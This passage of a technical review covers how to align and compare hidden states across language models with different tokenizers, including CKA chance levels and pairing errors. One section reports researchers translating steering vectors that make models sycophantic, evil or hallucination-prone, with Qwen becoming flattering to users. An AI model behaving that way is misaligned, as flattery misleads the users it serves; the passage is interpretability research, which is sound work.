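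5. If no amount of growth produces a match, stop and return the pairs found so far.

For example, one tokenizer may encode "1989" as one token while another splits it into "198" and "9". The algorithm compares "1989" with "198", adds "9" to the shorter window and finds a match. It then pairs the state at "1989" with the state at "9", since both models have processed the full year by then. In "unbelievable results", the windows grow until both contain "unbelievable", which gives the same two rows as the shared boundaries. On clean text, the two methods should always give the same pairs, because a window closes at the first point where both models have covered the same text.

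Jiralerspong and Bricken tested the algorithm on 1,000 texts, a mix of web pages and chatbot conversations. It aligned 992 of them completely for Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, and 991 for GPT-OSS-20B and a DeepSeek model built on Qwen3-8B. Of the eight failures in the first pair, seven were chat texts, six contained special characters such as curly quotation marks, arrows or box-drawing symbols, and two were in Korean. In the second pair, eight of the nine failures contained special characters, most often unusual quotation marks.

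These counts of texts don't give the share of tokens lost. When the algorithm fails near the start of a long conversation, it discards almost the whole conversation. Jiralerspong and Bricken argue that the failures are too few to hide important features, because such features also appear in similar text that did align. That seems right for a broad feature such as political slant, but it's less convincing for a feature that responds only to emoji or Korean, because the failures cluster in that kind of text.

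*SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) extended the algorithm to four models of 1 to 2 billion parameters, from the Qwen3, Llama 3.2, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3 families. It limited each window to 16 tokens per model and, after a failure, resumed with the next chunk of text. It also reported in much more detail what the algorithm keeps. On 4 million aligned positions of English educational web text, 93.0% of the windows closed at once, with a single token from each model. The aligned positions made up between 91% and 93% of each model's tokens. Of all tokens, 2% to 3% were lost because they were special tokens or whitespace, and 0.05% were lost in failed windows. Most of the other lost tokens were inside longer windows.

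### One state per word

A third method treats each word as one item. The researcher splits the text at spaces, finds the tokens that each model uses for each word, and reduces their states to one per word. This can be the state at the first token, the state at the last token, or the average over all the word's tokens.

For causal models, the last piece of each word is the safest choice because its state comes after the model has processed the whole word. The first piece is a poor choice, since the state at "un" is computed without access to "believable". Most tokenizers also end a token at the end of each word, so word ends are usually among the shared boundaries. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) uses the last piece for models ranging from BERT to Llama-3.1-8B, citing earlier evidence that this is where the whole word's meaning is represented.

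The average is harder to judge. In "unbelievable", it combines three states for model A and two for model B, and some of them precede the end of the word. Antall and Saha (2026), in *What Do Tokenizer Comparisons Measure?*, offer a simple model of what averaging does. Suppose that each piece's state is the representation one wants, plus an offset specific to that piece, plus noise with variance σ² and correlation ρ between pieces. Averaging m pieces then lowers the noise variance by

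σ²(1 − ρ)(m − 1)/m.

If the noise is uncorrelated, averaging removes two-thirds of it from A's three pieces but only half from B's two. The number of pieces can therefore affect the comparison even if the two models represent the word equally well. The choice matters little when the pieces' states are highly correlated (ρ close to 1), as they may be in a well-trained model that uses a lot of context.

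Their experiments support both halves of this account. They trained models to find dates and the names of people, places and organisations in Amharic and Hausa news, and read each word's label from either its first piece or the average of its pieces. In small models trained from scratch, that choice changed the F1 score (an accuracy measure, here from 0 to 100) by up to 13.4 points. It also reversed the result of every comparison between byte-pair encoding and the tokenizers that split Amharic words into roots and patterns. In two pretrained encoders, it changed the score by less than one point.

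Antall and Saha also review earlier tests that disagree about the best choice. In one, the first piece was weakest for grammatical tasks in two multilingual encoders, and in another, the last piece beat the average in two other models. All of these studies measured accuracy on a task, and a choice that improves accuracy may not affect similarity between models in the same way. It would be sensible to compute the score with both the last piece and the average and report any difference.

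Word-level pairing also needs a rule for tokens that contain parts of two words. The matching routine in *Experience Sharing in Mutual Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneous Language Models* (2026) assumes there are no such tokens. If it finds one, it either divides the token's value between the words by character count or retokenizes the whole sequence. Division works for the log-probabilities that the routine handles, but a hidden state that includes information from part of the next word can't be divided this way, so it's better to drop the word. For languages such as Chinese and Thai, which don't put spaces between words, shared boundaries are easier to define than words.

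### Identical strings

The strictest method keeps only tokens with the same string in both models. If the researcher also requires them to cover the same bytes, both models' states are computed from the same text. In the example, this leaves one row, " results", and drops "unbelievable" from the comparison.

Some studies match vocabulary entries instead of using running text. In *Where a Model Sends Its Own Repeated Token*, Vera Zúñiga (2026) gave each model only a single token followed by a copy of itself, so there was no earlier text to match, and recorded the most probable next token. Comparing these predictions as decoded strings identified a model's family in 83% of cases, against 14% by chance.

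Using only tokens that all the models share leaves a very selective set. Vera Zúñiga started with 4,090 candidates, mostly frequent English words with and without a leading space, and kept those that were a single token in every model. For twelve models trained on the same English-heavy collection, 3,471 candidates remained. Adding one model with a vocabulary of 30,000 mostly non-Latin tokens reduced the set to 152.

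The methods give these results for "unbelievable results":

| Method | Pairs (A with B) | Have both read the same text? |
|---|---|---|
| Shared byte boundaries | able with ievable; results with results | Yes |
| Decoded windows, last token | The same two | Yes |
| One state per word, last piece | The same two | Yes |
| One state per word, average | un, believ, able with unbel, ievable; results with results | Only by the end of each word |
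| Identical strings, same bytes | results with results | Yes |
| Position number | un with unbel; believ with ievable; able with results | No |

Pairing by position number gives the most rows, which is one reason why the mistake is easy to miss.

### Matched neurons and two controls

Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, also use shared byte boundaries, but they average each model's activations over all the tokens between neighbouring boundaries. For "unbelievable", the average covers three tokens in model A and two in model B. Averaging can preserve a response to the beginning of the word that no longer appears at the last token, but it also includes positions where the two models have read different amounts of text.

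One study compares neurons rather than hidden states, where a neuron is a single number computed inside a layer at each position. For every neuron in one model, it finds the neuron in the other whose activations correlate with it most strongly over about 10 million tokens. It keeps the pair if each neuron is the other's best match, and calls the members of these pairs Rosetta Neurons. Across the Pythia, GPT-2, OPT and Qwen2.5 families, from about 100 million to 30 billion parameters, the number of pairs grew roughly as the total number of neurons to the power 0.5 to 0.7, so two models with four times as many neurons in total had about 2 to 2.6 times as many pairs.

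A larger model has more candidates, so some growth could come from chance matches. Dravid and colleagues tested this with two controls. In the first, they applied the whole procedure to untrained networks, using three random initializations. They found very few matches and no consistent growth with size, so the architecture and the number of candidates can't explain the result.

In the second control, they kept the trained networks but shuffled the aligned positions of one model before computing the correlations. Each neuron kept the same activation values, but at the wrong places in the text. The number of matches fell to between about 20 and 100, again without a trend. The matches therefore depend on both models reading the same text at the same position, which the alignment is meant to ensure.

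Dravid and colleagues also used a single matched neuron from Pythia-6.9B to pick out JavaScript functions from a collection of code in several languages, with an F1 of 0.98. An unmatched neuron that also responded to JavaScript reached 0.09. This is one hand-picked case, but accidental matches would be unlikely to produce it.

Both controls are worth copying, though their results don't transfer to other measures. Usama and Chang found that untrained models had a higher CKA than trained ones on their benchmark problems, so a low count of neuron matches in untrained networks doesn't imply a low CKA. A complete shuffle shows that some alignment is necessary, but it wouldn't reveal subtler errors, such as 5% of the rows being wrong or every row being off by one token.

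A more demanding test for a comparison of hidden states is to shift one model's rows by one position within each text, in each direction, and recompute the score each time. If the pairs are correct, the score should be highest without a shift. If the score barely changes, it mostly reflects what neighbouring tokens have in common, such as the topic of the text, and depends little on individual tokens.

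### Steering vectors as a check

Jiralerspong and Bricken tested their alignment through its consequences. A steering vector is a direction that a researcher adds to a model's hidden states to change its behaviour. They took vectors that make Llama sycophantic, evil or prone to hallucination, and translated them for Qwen in three steps:

1. Among the crosscoder features that both models share, find the ten whose directions in Llama are closest to the steering vector by cosine.
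2. Average the directions of the same ten features in Qwen, weighting each by its cosine from the first step.
3. Rescale the result to the length of the original vector and add it to Qwen's hidden states.

With the translated sycophancy vector, Qwen's responses were flattering to the user in much the same way as Llama's were with the original vector. The highest cosine similarity between any of the three vectors and any of the 131,072 features was 0.38, so none of the vectors was a copy of a feature.

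This is good evidence that most of the pairs were right. A crosscoder learns which directions correspond by seeing paired states, and it couldn't have learned this from pairs that came from unrelated text. But the test doesn't measure how many pairs were wrong, because training on 100 million pairs can average out a modest share of errors. Errors wouldn't average out in the same way in a similarity score computed from a few thousand rows.

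Linear prediction is a check that takes less compute, since it needs no crosscoder. Ognev and colleagues fitted a linear map on 1.7 million aligned positions to predict one model's states from another's. The map explained 61% of the variance on new text, averaged over the twelve ordered pairs of their four models. It would have explained little if the rows had been badly misaligned.

A failure in such a test may have a cause other than the alignment. *Ventriloquist LLMs* (2026) paired final-layer states by character positions and fitted linear maps between models. The maps failed for every pairing of a Gemma model with a model from another family, and the tokenizers in those pairs had little in common. But maps between the smallest Gemma model and other Gemma models also failed, even though these models use the same tokenizer, so tokenizer differences can't be the only cause.

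### How pairing goes wrong

Most errors come from small differences in how software stores text. Many tokenizers attach the space before a word to the word's first token and store it as a symbol, such as "Ġ" or "▁". BERT's tokenizer instead leaves the starts of words plain and marks continuations with "##". If the code compares the stored strings, "Ġresults" and "▁results" don't match, although both represent " results". *TokSuite* (2025), a project that trains otherwise identical models with different tokenizers, handles these symbols first and then matches vocabulary entries by their bytes.

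Removing the markers altogether creates the opposite problem. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (2025) reduces "▁house", "Ġhouse" and "##house" to "house" before measuring how much vocabularies overlap, and finds that the overlap often exceeds 60%. Removing the markers is reasonable for comparing vocabularies, but when pairing states it could match the word "house" with the second half of "greenhouse".

Some tokenizers lowercase the text, remove accents or replace special characters with ordinary ones before splitting it. The single character "ﬁ" takes three bytes, but the letters "fi" that replace it take two, so every later byte position is off by one. Ognev and colleagues apply the same normalization to both decoded strings before comparing them, which lets the windows close. This doesn't change the models' inputs, however. If one tokenizer lowercases its input, its model receives "us" where the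 other receives "US", and the row pairs two different inputs.

Characters outside basic English take two to four bytes each, which causes two kinds of error. The first comes from mixing units. "Café" has four characters but five bytes, so if one model's positions are measured in characters and the other's in bytes, they disagree from that word onwards. The second occurs when a tokenizer splits a character. Decoding part of a character gives a replacement symbol that matches nothing, so the window keeps growing until the character is complete. Of the nine windows that failed in a repeat of Ognev and colleagues' alignment, seven were in Khmer, Hebrew or Lao, whose characters some tokenizers had split. The other two contained 17-digit numbers, which Qwen3 and Gemma 3 split into one token per digit, exceeding the limit of 16 tokens. Using shared byte boundaries avoids both causes of failure,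 because it requires no decoding and no limit on window length.

Special tokens, such as a marker for the start of the text, take up a position without covering any of the text. They need no row of their own, but they still affect later states. Chat models also have their own templates, which add markers and sometimes a standard instruction before the user's message, so two models given the same message can receive different text. The simplest solution is to give both models plain text without a template.

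The first token can also distort the comparison. Jiralerspong and Bricken found states in Qwen with norms up to ten times the median, especially at the first token, and excluded states with norms more than twice the median from training. A few such rows can dominate CKA, which depends on squared norms. If only one model starts with a special marker, the unusually large state may fall on the marker in that model and on the first word in the other.

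Code that pairs tokens by position number drifts once the tokenizers disagree. If one tokenizer produces an extra token at position 10 of a 1,000-token text, and nothing later compensates, about 990 rows are wrong. Code that searches for the next matching string can also drift, because it may match the wrong "the" and continue from there. Byte positions can't drift this way, because the code measures each one from the start of the text.

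Tokenizers can produce similar token counts even when their tokens don't line up. In Ognev and colleagues' data, the four tokenizers used between 364 and 374 tokens per chunk on average, so pairing by position number would keep at least 97% of the tokens, more than the correct alignment does. But 7% of the windows needed more than one token from at least one model. If these were evenly spread, the first would come after about 14 windows in a chunk of roughly 350. From then on, tokens with the same position number could cover different text in some of the models.

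| Cause | How it shows | What to log |
|---|---|---|
| Whitespace markers | Few tokens that start a word find a partner | Share of word-initial tokens kept, for each model |
| Text normalization | Decoding all the tokens doesn't return the original text | Number of texts that fail this test, for each tokenizer |
| Multi-byte characters | Replacement symbols, very long windows, several tokens with the same end | Share of tokens kept in each script, and the longest window |
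| Special tokens | The first rows are much longer vectors than the rest | Markers and templates used, and the lengths of the first five states |
| Drift | Pairs agree early in a text but not later, or the score rises after a shift | The last 20 bytes read by each model in a random sample of rows, and the scores after a shift of one row either way |

A program can also check every row directly by storing the byte position where each of the two tokens ends and stopping with an error if the positions differ.

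### Which tokens survive

Even when every pair is correct, leaving out the unpaired tokens changes what the score measures, because the remaining tokens aren't a random sample. Tokenizers learn their vocabularies from frequency, so common words tend to be single tokens in every tokenizer, while rare words are split in different places. The comparison therefore leaves out states inside rare words.

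The strength of the selection depends on the method. Shared boundaries and word-level pairing drop the inner pieces of "unbelievable" but keep the state at its end. Pairing only identical strings drops the word completely and leaves mostly common words and punctuation. Every method that needs a shared end also loses tokens in numbers. Minixhofer and colleagues note that Llama 3 has tokens of up to three digits, while Qwen2 splits every number into single digits. If Llama 3 groups digits from the left, it splits "123456" into two tokens, while Qwen2 splits it into six. The only shared ends come after 3 and 6, so both of Llama 3's tokens are kept but four of Qwen2's six are dropped.

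The available evidence suggests a moderate effect on agreement, at least for English. Ognev and colleagues counted the features that all four of their models selected at the same position, and the count for rare content words was about nine-tenths of the overall count. That estimate covers only tokens that the alignment kept, and the features came from a dictionary they had trained to be shared across the models. The gap may therefore be larger for discarded tokens and for ordinary hidden states.

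Repeated words can raise CKA in a second way. A thousand rows may include fifty of "the" and forty of "of", and the states for each word tend to lie close together. These groups alone can produce a high CKA, as topic did for the cooking and football sentences. One can test for this by recomputing the score after either limiting each string to a fixed number of rows or subtracting each string's average state from its rows.

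Selection can also distort a ranking of model pairs. Two models with nearly identical tokenizers keep almost all their tokens, while two with very different tokenizers keep fewer tokens, and more common ones. If each pair uses its own rows, some of the difference between pairs' scores may come from which tokens were kept. Using only the boundaries that all the tokenizers share gives every pair the same rows, but one unusual tokenizer can then remove many rows from the whole study. In that case, the ranking is worth computing both with and without that model.

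Every token-level score should therefore be reported with the share of tokens kept for each model. In "unbelievable results", it is 2 of 4 for A and 2 of 3 for B. An overall share can hide large gaps, so the log should also include the share by word frequency, by script, and for digits and code, along with how much text the program discarded after failed matches. A comparison that keeps 92% of all tokens but only a third of one model's digits may be reliable for prose but provide little evidence about how the two models represent numbers.

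## How the tokenizer changes the states being compared

Two models' hidden states can differ even at tokens that end at the same byte, because the tokenizers split the preceding text differently. For example, model A must combine information from three tokens to represent "unbelievable", while model B needs only two. The effect tends to be largest in the early layers, where little information from the separate tokens has been combined. It can return near the output, where each model's states are used to predict a token from its own vocabulary.

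### Assembling a word from its pieces

Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, measured this assembly inside single models. They took about 8,900 English words that Llama 2 7B's tokenizer keeps whole and ran each one twice, once as a single token and once split into smaller tokens from the same vocabulary, such as "ta" and "ble" for "table". They computed the cosine similarity between the two states at the word's last token in layer 30 of 32.

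Some splits preserved the word's state much better than others. Splitting "folder" after "fo" gave a state with a cosine of 0.94 to the whole word's state, but splitting "food" after "fo" gave only 0.51. Among the fifth of splits with the highest cosines, the model's top next-token prediction matched its prediction after the whole word 78% of the time, compared with 24% in the lowest fifth. A bad split can therefore still affect the state near the end of the network.

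To find which layers assemble a word from its pieces, Busigin and Pinter copied states from successful runs into failed ones, one layer at a time. For words in two pieces, copying the state after layer 2 closed 80% of the gap between a failed and a successful run. For words in six pieces, it took until layer 6 to close that much. Across twelve models, those with rotary position encoding, which most recent models use, reached 80% after 1 to 5 layers. Those that learn a separate vector for each position, such as GPT-2, took 5 to 10 layers. At layer 4, GPT-2 may therefore still be assembling a word that Llama has already assembled.

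Two other studies place this process early. *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (2024) found that in the early layers of Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, the last position of a multi-token word or name loses information about the individual tokens. In *SUBTOKENTEST*, Hou, Hu and Zhang (2026) trained simple classifiers to read a word's letters from its last token in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The classifiers' accuracy rose sharply within the first two or three layers.

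Busigin and Pinter's method only works for words that the tokenizer can also keep as a single token. Tokenizers differ most on rare words and technical terms, which have no single-token state to compare with.

### Feeding a model one character at a time

In *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested an extreme case in which every character is its own token. They gave three models questions from four multiple-choice benchmarks in this form, then searched the hidden states for the tokens each model's tokenizer would normally produce. At each layer, they compared every state with the model's input embeddings (the vectors it assigns to tokens before the first layer) and listed the five best matches. They counted a normal token as recovered if it appeared in any of these lists.

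| Model | Usual tokens recovered at the best layer | Accuracy lost with characters |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 96–97% | 4–8 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 51–55% | 2–9 points |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 56–71% | 31–36 points |

Gemma recovered most tokens in its early layers, and they stayed recoverable in later layers. Llama recovered about a quarter early and most of the rest only in the middle to late layers. Counting a token only when it appeared at its own characters lowered the scores slightly, but the patterns remained. Splitting words at random into larger pieces gave similar curves.

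The models also use the recovered words. Removing a token's direction from the states at its characters reduced accuracy substantially when the removal began in the early layers, but hardly at all when it began in the late layers. In one example, Yang and colleagues stopped the characters of "France" from exchanging information in a question about its capital. The probability of "Paris" fell from 0.9998 to 0.18, while Rome, Berlin and Madrid became likely answers. The model retained the information that the question asked for a capital but partly lost the information about which country.

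Qwen recovered fewer tokens than Llama but lost far less accuracy, so the best-layer score doesn't predict how much accuracy a model loses. A low score may only mean that the states represent the word in a form that doesn't line up with the input embeddings. Early recovery was a better predictor among models of the same family.

Ordinary tokenizers split far fewer words than this, so they should cause less disruption. But the models rebuild split words at different depths. If researchers pair layers by relative depth, they may pair a Gemma layer that has rebuilt the words with a Llama layer that hasn't.

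### From token identity to the next token

Before the first layer, a state is the vector for its token, whatever came before it. At the end of "unbelievable", model A has the vector for "able" and model B has the vector for "ievable". The next few layers add context, but their states still depend heavily on which token is at that position.

The last layers instead have to predict the next token. Suppose both models have processed the text just before "unbelievable". To predict that word, model A must give a high probability to "un" and model B to "unbel". Their final states can therefore differ even if both models predict the same word. *DEPART* cites several earlier studies that report a similar pattern in multilingual models, in which the form of the tokens dominates the early layers, the output language shapes the late ones, and the middle layers depend least on the language.

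In *TOKDRIFT*, Li, Deng and Nie (2025) measured how much a change in tokens alters a model's states at each layer. They rewrote Java and Python code to change its tokens but not what the program does, using six rules for renaming variables and functions and eighteen for adding spaces. For example, adding a space after the dot in ".factorial" changes the tokens from ".factor" and "ial" to "." and " factorial". They ran Qwen2.5-Coder-32B on the code before and after each change and compared the states at the last token of each changed stretch by cosine similarity.

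The cosine was close to 0 at the input, rose and mostly levelled off in the middle layers, and fell at the last layer. It stayed low even in the middle layers for two spacing rules, one that changes "()" to "( )" and one that adds a space between a closing bracket and a full stop.

These rewrites change the text as well as the tokens, so they don't fully isolate the tokenizer's effect. In Java code on GitHub, "( )" is only about 0.14% as common as "()", and the model may treat it as unusual. Some of the similarity in the middle layers may also come from a large direction that hidden states share, which cosine doesn't remove. The model's answers give somewhat cleaner evidence. Renaming changed 10.6% of the answers between right and wrong when it altered how names split into pieces, compared with 6.6% when the pieces stayed the same.

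### Five pairs of small models

In 2026, an independent researcher compared six models of about 1 to 3 billion parameters in five pairs. The researcher used 10,000 texts from a public sample of the Pile, a large training collection, with one row per text. Taking states from nine depths in each model gave 81 layer combinations per pair. The researcher scored these with debiased CKA, which corrects for raw CKA's tendency to be too high.

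| Pair | Highest CKA | Average CKA |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B and Llama 3.2 3B | 0.914 | 0.605 |
| Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.222 | 0.112 |
| Llama 3.2 1B and Pythia 1.4B | 0.208 | 0.053 |
| Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B | 0.184 | 0.100 |
| Llama 3.2 3B and Pythia 2.8B | 0.181 | 0.052 |

The gap between models from the same family and models from different families may partly reflect their tokenizers, as well as how they organise text. The two Llama models scored highest at layer 0, the start of the network, with 0.914 compared with 0.886 at their final layers. The researcher was surprised by the layer 0 result and attributed it to the shared tokenizer and probably similar embeddings.

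A shared tokenizer can produce a score like this even if the embeddings have nothing in common. Suppose each row is the embedding of a single token, and two models with the same tokenizer have random, unrelated embeddings of length 1. In both models, two rows with the same token have a dot product of 1, and two rows with different tokens have a dot product near 0, with an average square of 1/d. If c is the share of row pairs that have the same token, debiased CKA is roughly

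c / (c + (1 − c)/d).

With d = 2,048, this is 0.95 for c = 1% and still 0.67 for c = 0.1%. The rows fall into the same groups in both models because the input tokens are the same, and this raises CKA. Averaging each text's embeddings has a similar effect, because texts with many tokens in common are close together in both models. Models with different tokenizers also share some of these groups, since both tokenizers usually keep common words whole, but the agreement is weaker.

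Besides their tokenizer, the Llama models share a developer and had similar training data. Meta made both by pruning the larger Llama 3.1 8B, so their embeddings may also have a common origin. The other four pairs differ in developer, training data and tokenizer, so we cannot determine from these five pairs which of these differences matters most.

### Transferring classifiers between the models

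To test whether the similarity was useful, the same researcher also fitted a linear map between the states of two models, using the 10,000 general texts. The map allowed a classifier trained on one model's states to be applied to the other's. The study tested two pairs, Llama 1B with Llama 3B and Gemma with Qwen.

| Task | Between the Llama models | Between Gemma and Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Is the news story about sport? | 97% | 71% |
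| Is the text toxic? | 74% | 64% |
| Which token comes next? | 59% | 5% |
| Which part of speech comes next? | 49% | 25–30% |

Guessing would give 50% on the first two tasks. On the third, a classifier trained directly on the target model reached 63% for Llama 3B and 75% for Qwen. The map between the Llama models therefore preserved most of the information needed, while the map between Gemma and Qwen preserved little beyond broad categories. A sentiment classifier transferred between Gemma and Qwen performed close to chance.

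The low agreement between Gemma and Qwen suggests a problem with the rows. The two models' next tokens matched only 10.3% of the time, which the researcher took as the ceiling for next-token transfer between them. But classifiers trained directly on each model were right 66.8% and 75.3% of the time. If both classifiers had been predicting the same word at the same place, they would have agreed on at least 42% of the texts (66.8 + 75.3 − 100). Even if each classifier was trained to predict its own model's output, two competent models given the same text should agree more than 10% of the time.

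A possible cause is that the code cut every text after a fixed number of tokens. The two Llama models would then have stopped at the same word, while Gemma and Qwen would often have stopped at different ones. The write-up doesn't specify where the texts ended or how each text became one row, so this is a guess. If it's right, the cross-family CKA scores are too low as well. The linear maps that Ognev and colleagues fitted between correctly matched positions also suggest that models from different families share more than a score of 0.2 indicates.

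The researcher acknowledges that the models were small, that the transfer tests used only one pair of each kind, and that the classifiers may not work on other kinds of text. Given these scores, it is reasonable to conclude that cross-family similarity is real but weak. However, the difference between 0.9 and 0.2 does not measure the effect of family alone.

### Models that differ only in the tokenizer

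To separate these causes, researchers need pairs in which the tokenizer and the training data vary independently. Some suitable pairs already exist:

| | Same tokenizer | Different tokenizers |
|---|---|---|
| Same training data | One model trained twice from different random starts | Pythia and Cerebras-GPT |
| Different training data | GPT-2 and OPT; Pythia and MPT-7B-8k | Llama and Pythia |

If the tokenizer matters most, the pairs in the left column should score higher than those in the right, particularly in the first and last layers. If the data matters most, the top row should score higher than the bottom. These pairs also differ in size and architecture, so models trained for the purpose would give a better test.

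*TokSuite* provides fourteen such models, each with about a billion parameters outside its embeddings. They share an architecture, a data mixture and starting weights, including the starting embeddings of any tokens they have in common. But each model trained on about 100 billion tokens, so the amount of text differed by tokenizer. The byte-level model trained on about 100 gigabytes of text, and the model with Gemma 2's tokenizer trained on about 471. The shared starting weights could also make these models more alike than models trained separately, so a high CKA between them would need to be checked against models with different starting weights.

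Meister (2026), in *TokEval*, trained models whose tokenizers differ in training data, algorithm and rules for splitting text before tokenization. *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (2026) used 33 of these training runs, covering 24 tokenizers. The runs use the same documents in the same order, and nine configurations have a second run with a different random seed. These repeated runs show how much two models differ when they have the same tokenizer and data.

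The published analyses of these models cover accuracy, robustness and compression. No one appears to have published a measurement of how similar the models' hidden states are, although anyone could now make one because the models have been released.

The closest evidence comes from *Alignment without Transfer* (2026), in which von Rad, Stenetorp and Lu trained 39 models of 1 billion parameters on one or two languages each. Each tokenizer had 64,000 tokens, divided among 419, 20, five or two languages. They then measured how often a sentence and its translation were each other's nearest match within a bilingual model.

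Sentences matched their translations much better when the tokenizer covered fewer languages, mainly in layers 0 to 8 of 16. For English and German, the first layer where at least 90% of sentences matched was layer 13 with the 419-language tokenizer and layer 10 with the two-language one. The later layers matched well with any of the tokenizers. Chinese was a partial exception, because its matches were worse with the two-language tokenizer than with the five-language one.

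This is good evidence that the tokenizer alone can change how a model arranges sentences, mostly in the first half of the network. But it compares two languages inside one model, so it doesn't show how much the tokenizer affects CKA between models. Von Rad and colleagues released their checkpoints, which could be used to measure this effect.

*TokenPrint* (2026) offers only indirect evidence on the role of data, because it identifies related models from their behaviour on tokens rather than their hidden states. Pythia and Cerebras models, which share a training collection but not a tokenizer, had an excess similarity of 0.35, compared with 0.15 for models with no known relationship. A shared tokenizer raised the raw scores but didn't explain all the structure. Hidden states may show the same pattern, but this method can't confirm that.

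A tokenizer can also change what a model learns. In *Convergent Evolution* (2026), small models learned to add six-digit numbers. The model's representations of numbers encoded their remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10 when the tokenizer split numbers into groups of three digits, but not when it kept most of the six-digit numbers whole. A low similarity score between these two models would reflect a real difference in what they represent, even though the tokenizer caused it.

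### Two checks for any comparison

A researcher can estimate how much splitting matters by running one model on two tokenizations of the same text:

1. Tokenize the texts in the usual way for model A.
2. Tokenize them again using only A's vocabulary, but place the cuts where model B's tokenizer places them as far as possible.
3. Pair the states at the bytes where both versions end a token.
4. Compute the similarity score between the two runs at every layer.

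Suppose model A scores 0.60 against itself at layer 2 and 0.95 at layer 12 when only the tokenization changes. A score of 0.55 between A and B is then close to A's score against itself at layer 2 but far below it at layer 12. The layer 2 score would be weak evidence that the models differ, because changing the tokens alone lowers the score almost as much.

*Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness* (2026) makes a simpler comparison, using single words. It takes the 1,000 most common English words, draws 50 random tokenizations of each, and measures at every layer how far the last token's state is from the one produced by the usual tokenization. It first scales the states to length 1, so a distance D corresponds to a cosine of 1 − D²/2.

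The result isn't a strict ceiling, because two different models could score higher than model A scores against itself. The altered splits were rare in A's training data, so A may process them poorly, as with "food", while model B receives the tokens it was trained on. The check also doesn't measure anything that the tokenizer changed during training, such as the remainders in the addition experiment.

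The other check is to report the score at layer 0 alongside the score at every later layer. Each layer adds its result to the vector it receives, so part of the original embedding can persist through the network. If two models start at 0.914 and end at 0.886, the final score is poor evidence that they process text similarly. If they start near 0 and reach 0.5 in the middle, the agreement must come from what the layers computed. Subtracting the layer 0 score from later scores wouldn't isolate the layers' contribution, because CKA scores aren't additive.

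Papers should also define layer 0, since some use it for the embeddings and others for the output of the first layer, which already contains some context.

If a comparison uses only the last state of each text, ending every text with the same word removes the effect of token identity at the input, provided both tokenizers keep that word whole. All the rows in a model then have the same embedding, and centring reduces them to zero, apart from any position information that the model adds at the input. Any similarity in later layers must come from the text before the final word, or from its length. The Winogrande prompts in the 2023 study of eleven models had this property because they all shared an ending.

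## How many rows there are, and what score chance gives

Two models that have nothing in common can still get a high CKA score if the comparison has few rows. The earlier four-text example is an extreme case. Of the 24 ways to pair model A's four rows with model B's, 16, including the correct one, give a CKA of 0.83, and the other 8 give 0.33. A random pairing therefore scores 0.67 on average and has a two-in-three chance of scoring as high as the correct one.

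The chance score depends on the measure, the number of rows and how the states are spread out, so it can differ between two pairs of models even when both pairs read the same texts.

### Why unrelated data score above zero

Fill X and Y with independent random numbers that have mean 0 and variance 1, so that every direction has the same variance (isotropic data). The size of each part of the CKA formula then follows from counting entries:

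- YᵀX has d₁d₂ entries, and each is a sum of n products with random signs. The entries average 0, but their squares average n, so ‖YᵀX‖² is about n·d₁·d₂.
- XᵀX has d₁ diagonal entries close to n, whose squares add up to about d₁n². It also has about d₁² other entries whose squares average n. Together they make ‖XᵀX‖² about n·d₁(n + d₁), and the same holds for Y with d₂.

Dividing the first result by the square root of the product of the other two gives

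chance CKA ≈ √( d₁d₂ / ((n + d₁)(n + d₂)) ).

When both models have width d, this is d/(n + d). For d = 4,096, it gives 0.80 with 1,024 rows, 0.29 with 10,000 and 0.04 with 100,000. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, cite the same approximation with n + 1 in place of n.

The squares cause the problem. CKA adds up squared products, so random agreements and disagreements both raise the total instead of cancelling.

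CKA compares the two models' tables of similarities between texts. Random vectors in thousands of dimensions have almost the same length and are almost perpendicular to one another. If both models produce such vectors, each text is similar to itself and about equally dissimilar to every other text in both tables, and CKA counts this as agreement. With only two rows, CKA is always exactly 1, because centring puts the two rows at opposite points in both models.

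Real hidden states usually have a lower chance level than isotropic data, because their variance is concentrated in fewer directions. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features*, measure the effective dimension with the participation ratio,

γ = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …),

where the λs are the variances along the principal directions. If 40 directions have equal variance and the rest have none, γ is 40. If a single direction has half the variance, γ cannot exceed 4, however wide the model is. For normally distributed data, replacing d with γ in the chance formula gives a good approximation:

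| Effective dimension of both models | 10 rows | 100 rows | 1,024 rows | 10,000 rows | 100,000 rows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.80 | 0.29 | 0.04 |
| 400 | 0.98 | 0.80 | 0.28 | 0.04 | 0.004 |
| 40 | 0.80 | 0.29 | 0.04 | 0.004 | 0.0004 |

For any particular dataset, the average CKA over all possible pairings of the rows is exactly √(g₁g₂)/(n − 1), where g₁ and g₂ are the participation ratios of the two centred matrices. Both ratios are 2 in the four-text example, so the average is 2/3, the 0.67 found above.

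The chance level may explain why Usama and Chang's untrained models had a higher average CKA (0.864) than their trained ones. Isotropic states of width 4,096 would score 0.84 by chance with the study's 800 rows. If the study used ordinary CKA and the untrained states were spread over many directions, the small number of rows could account for most of the score.

Murphy and colleagues show the same effect with real data. They compared two image classifiers with brain scans of people looking at 720 images. When they shuffled the images, pairing a classifier's response to one image with the brain's response to another, ordinary CKA fell only slightly. Without the shuffled scores for comparison, the original scores would have looked like evidence that the classifiers and the brain process images alike.

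### Missing centring and very long rows

Leaving out the centring step can push CKA towards 1 even with many rows. Let s be the share of the rows' average squared length that comes from their common mean. For two unrelated models with the same s and γ, and a large number of rows, uncentred CKA is roughly

s² / (s² + (1 − s)²/γ),

provided the mean doesn't lie along one of the main directions of variation. With γ = 40 and s = 0.5, this is 0.98. Researchers should also centre after selecting the rows. If they centre a whole web collection and then score only its recipes, the recipes still share an offset.

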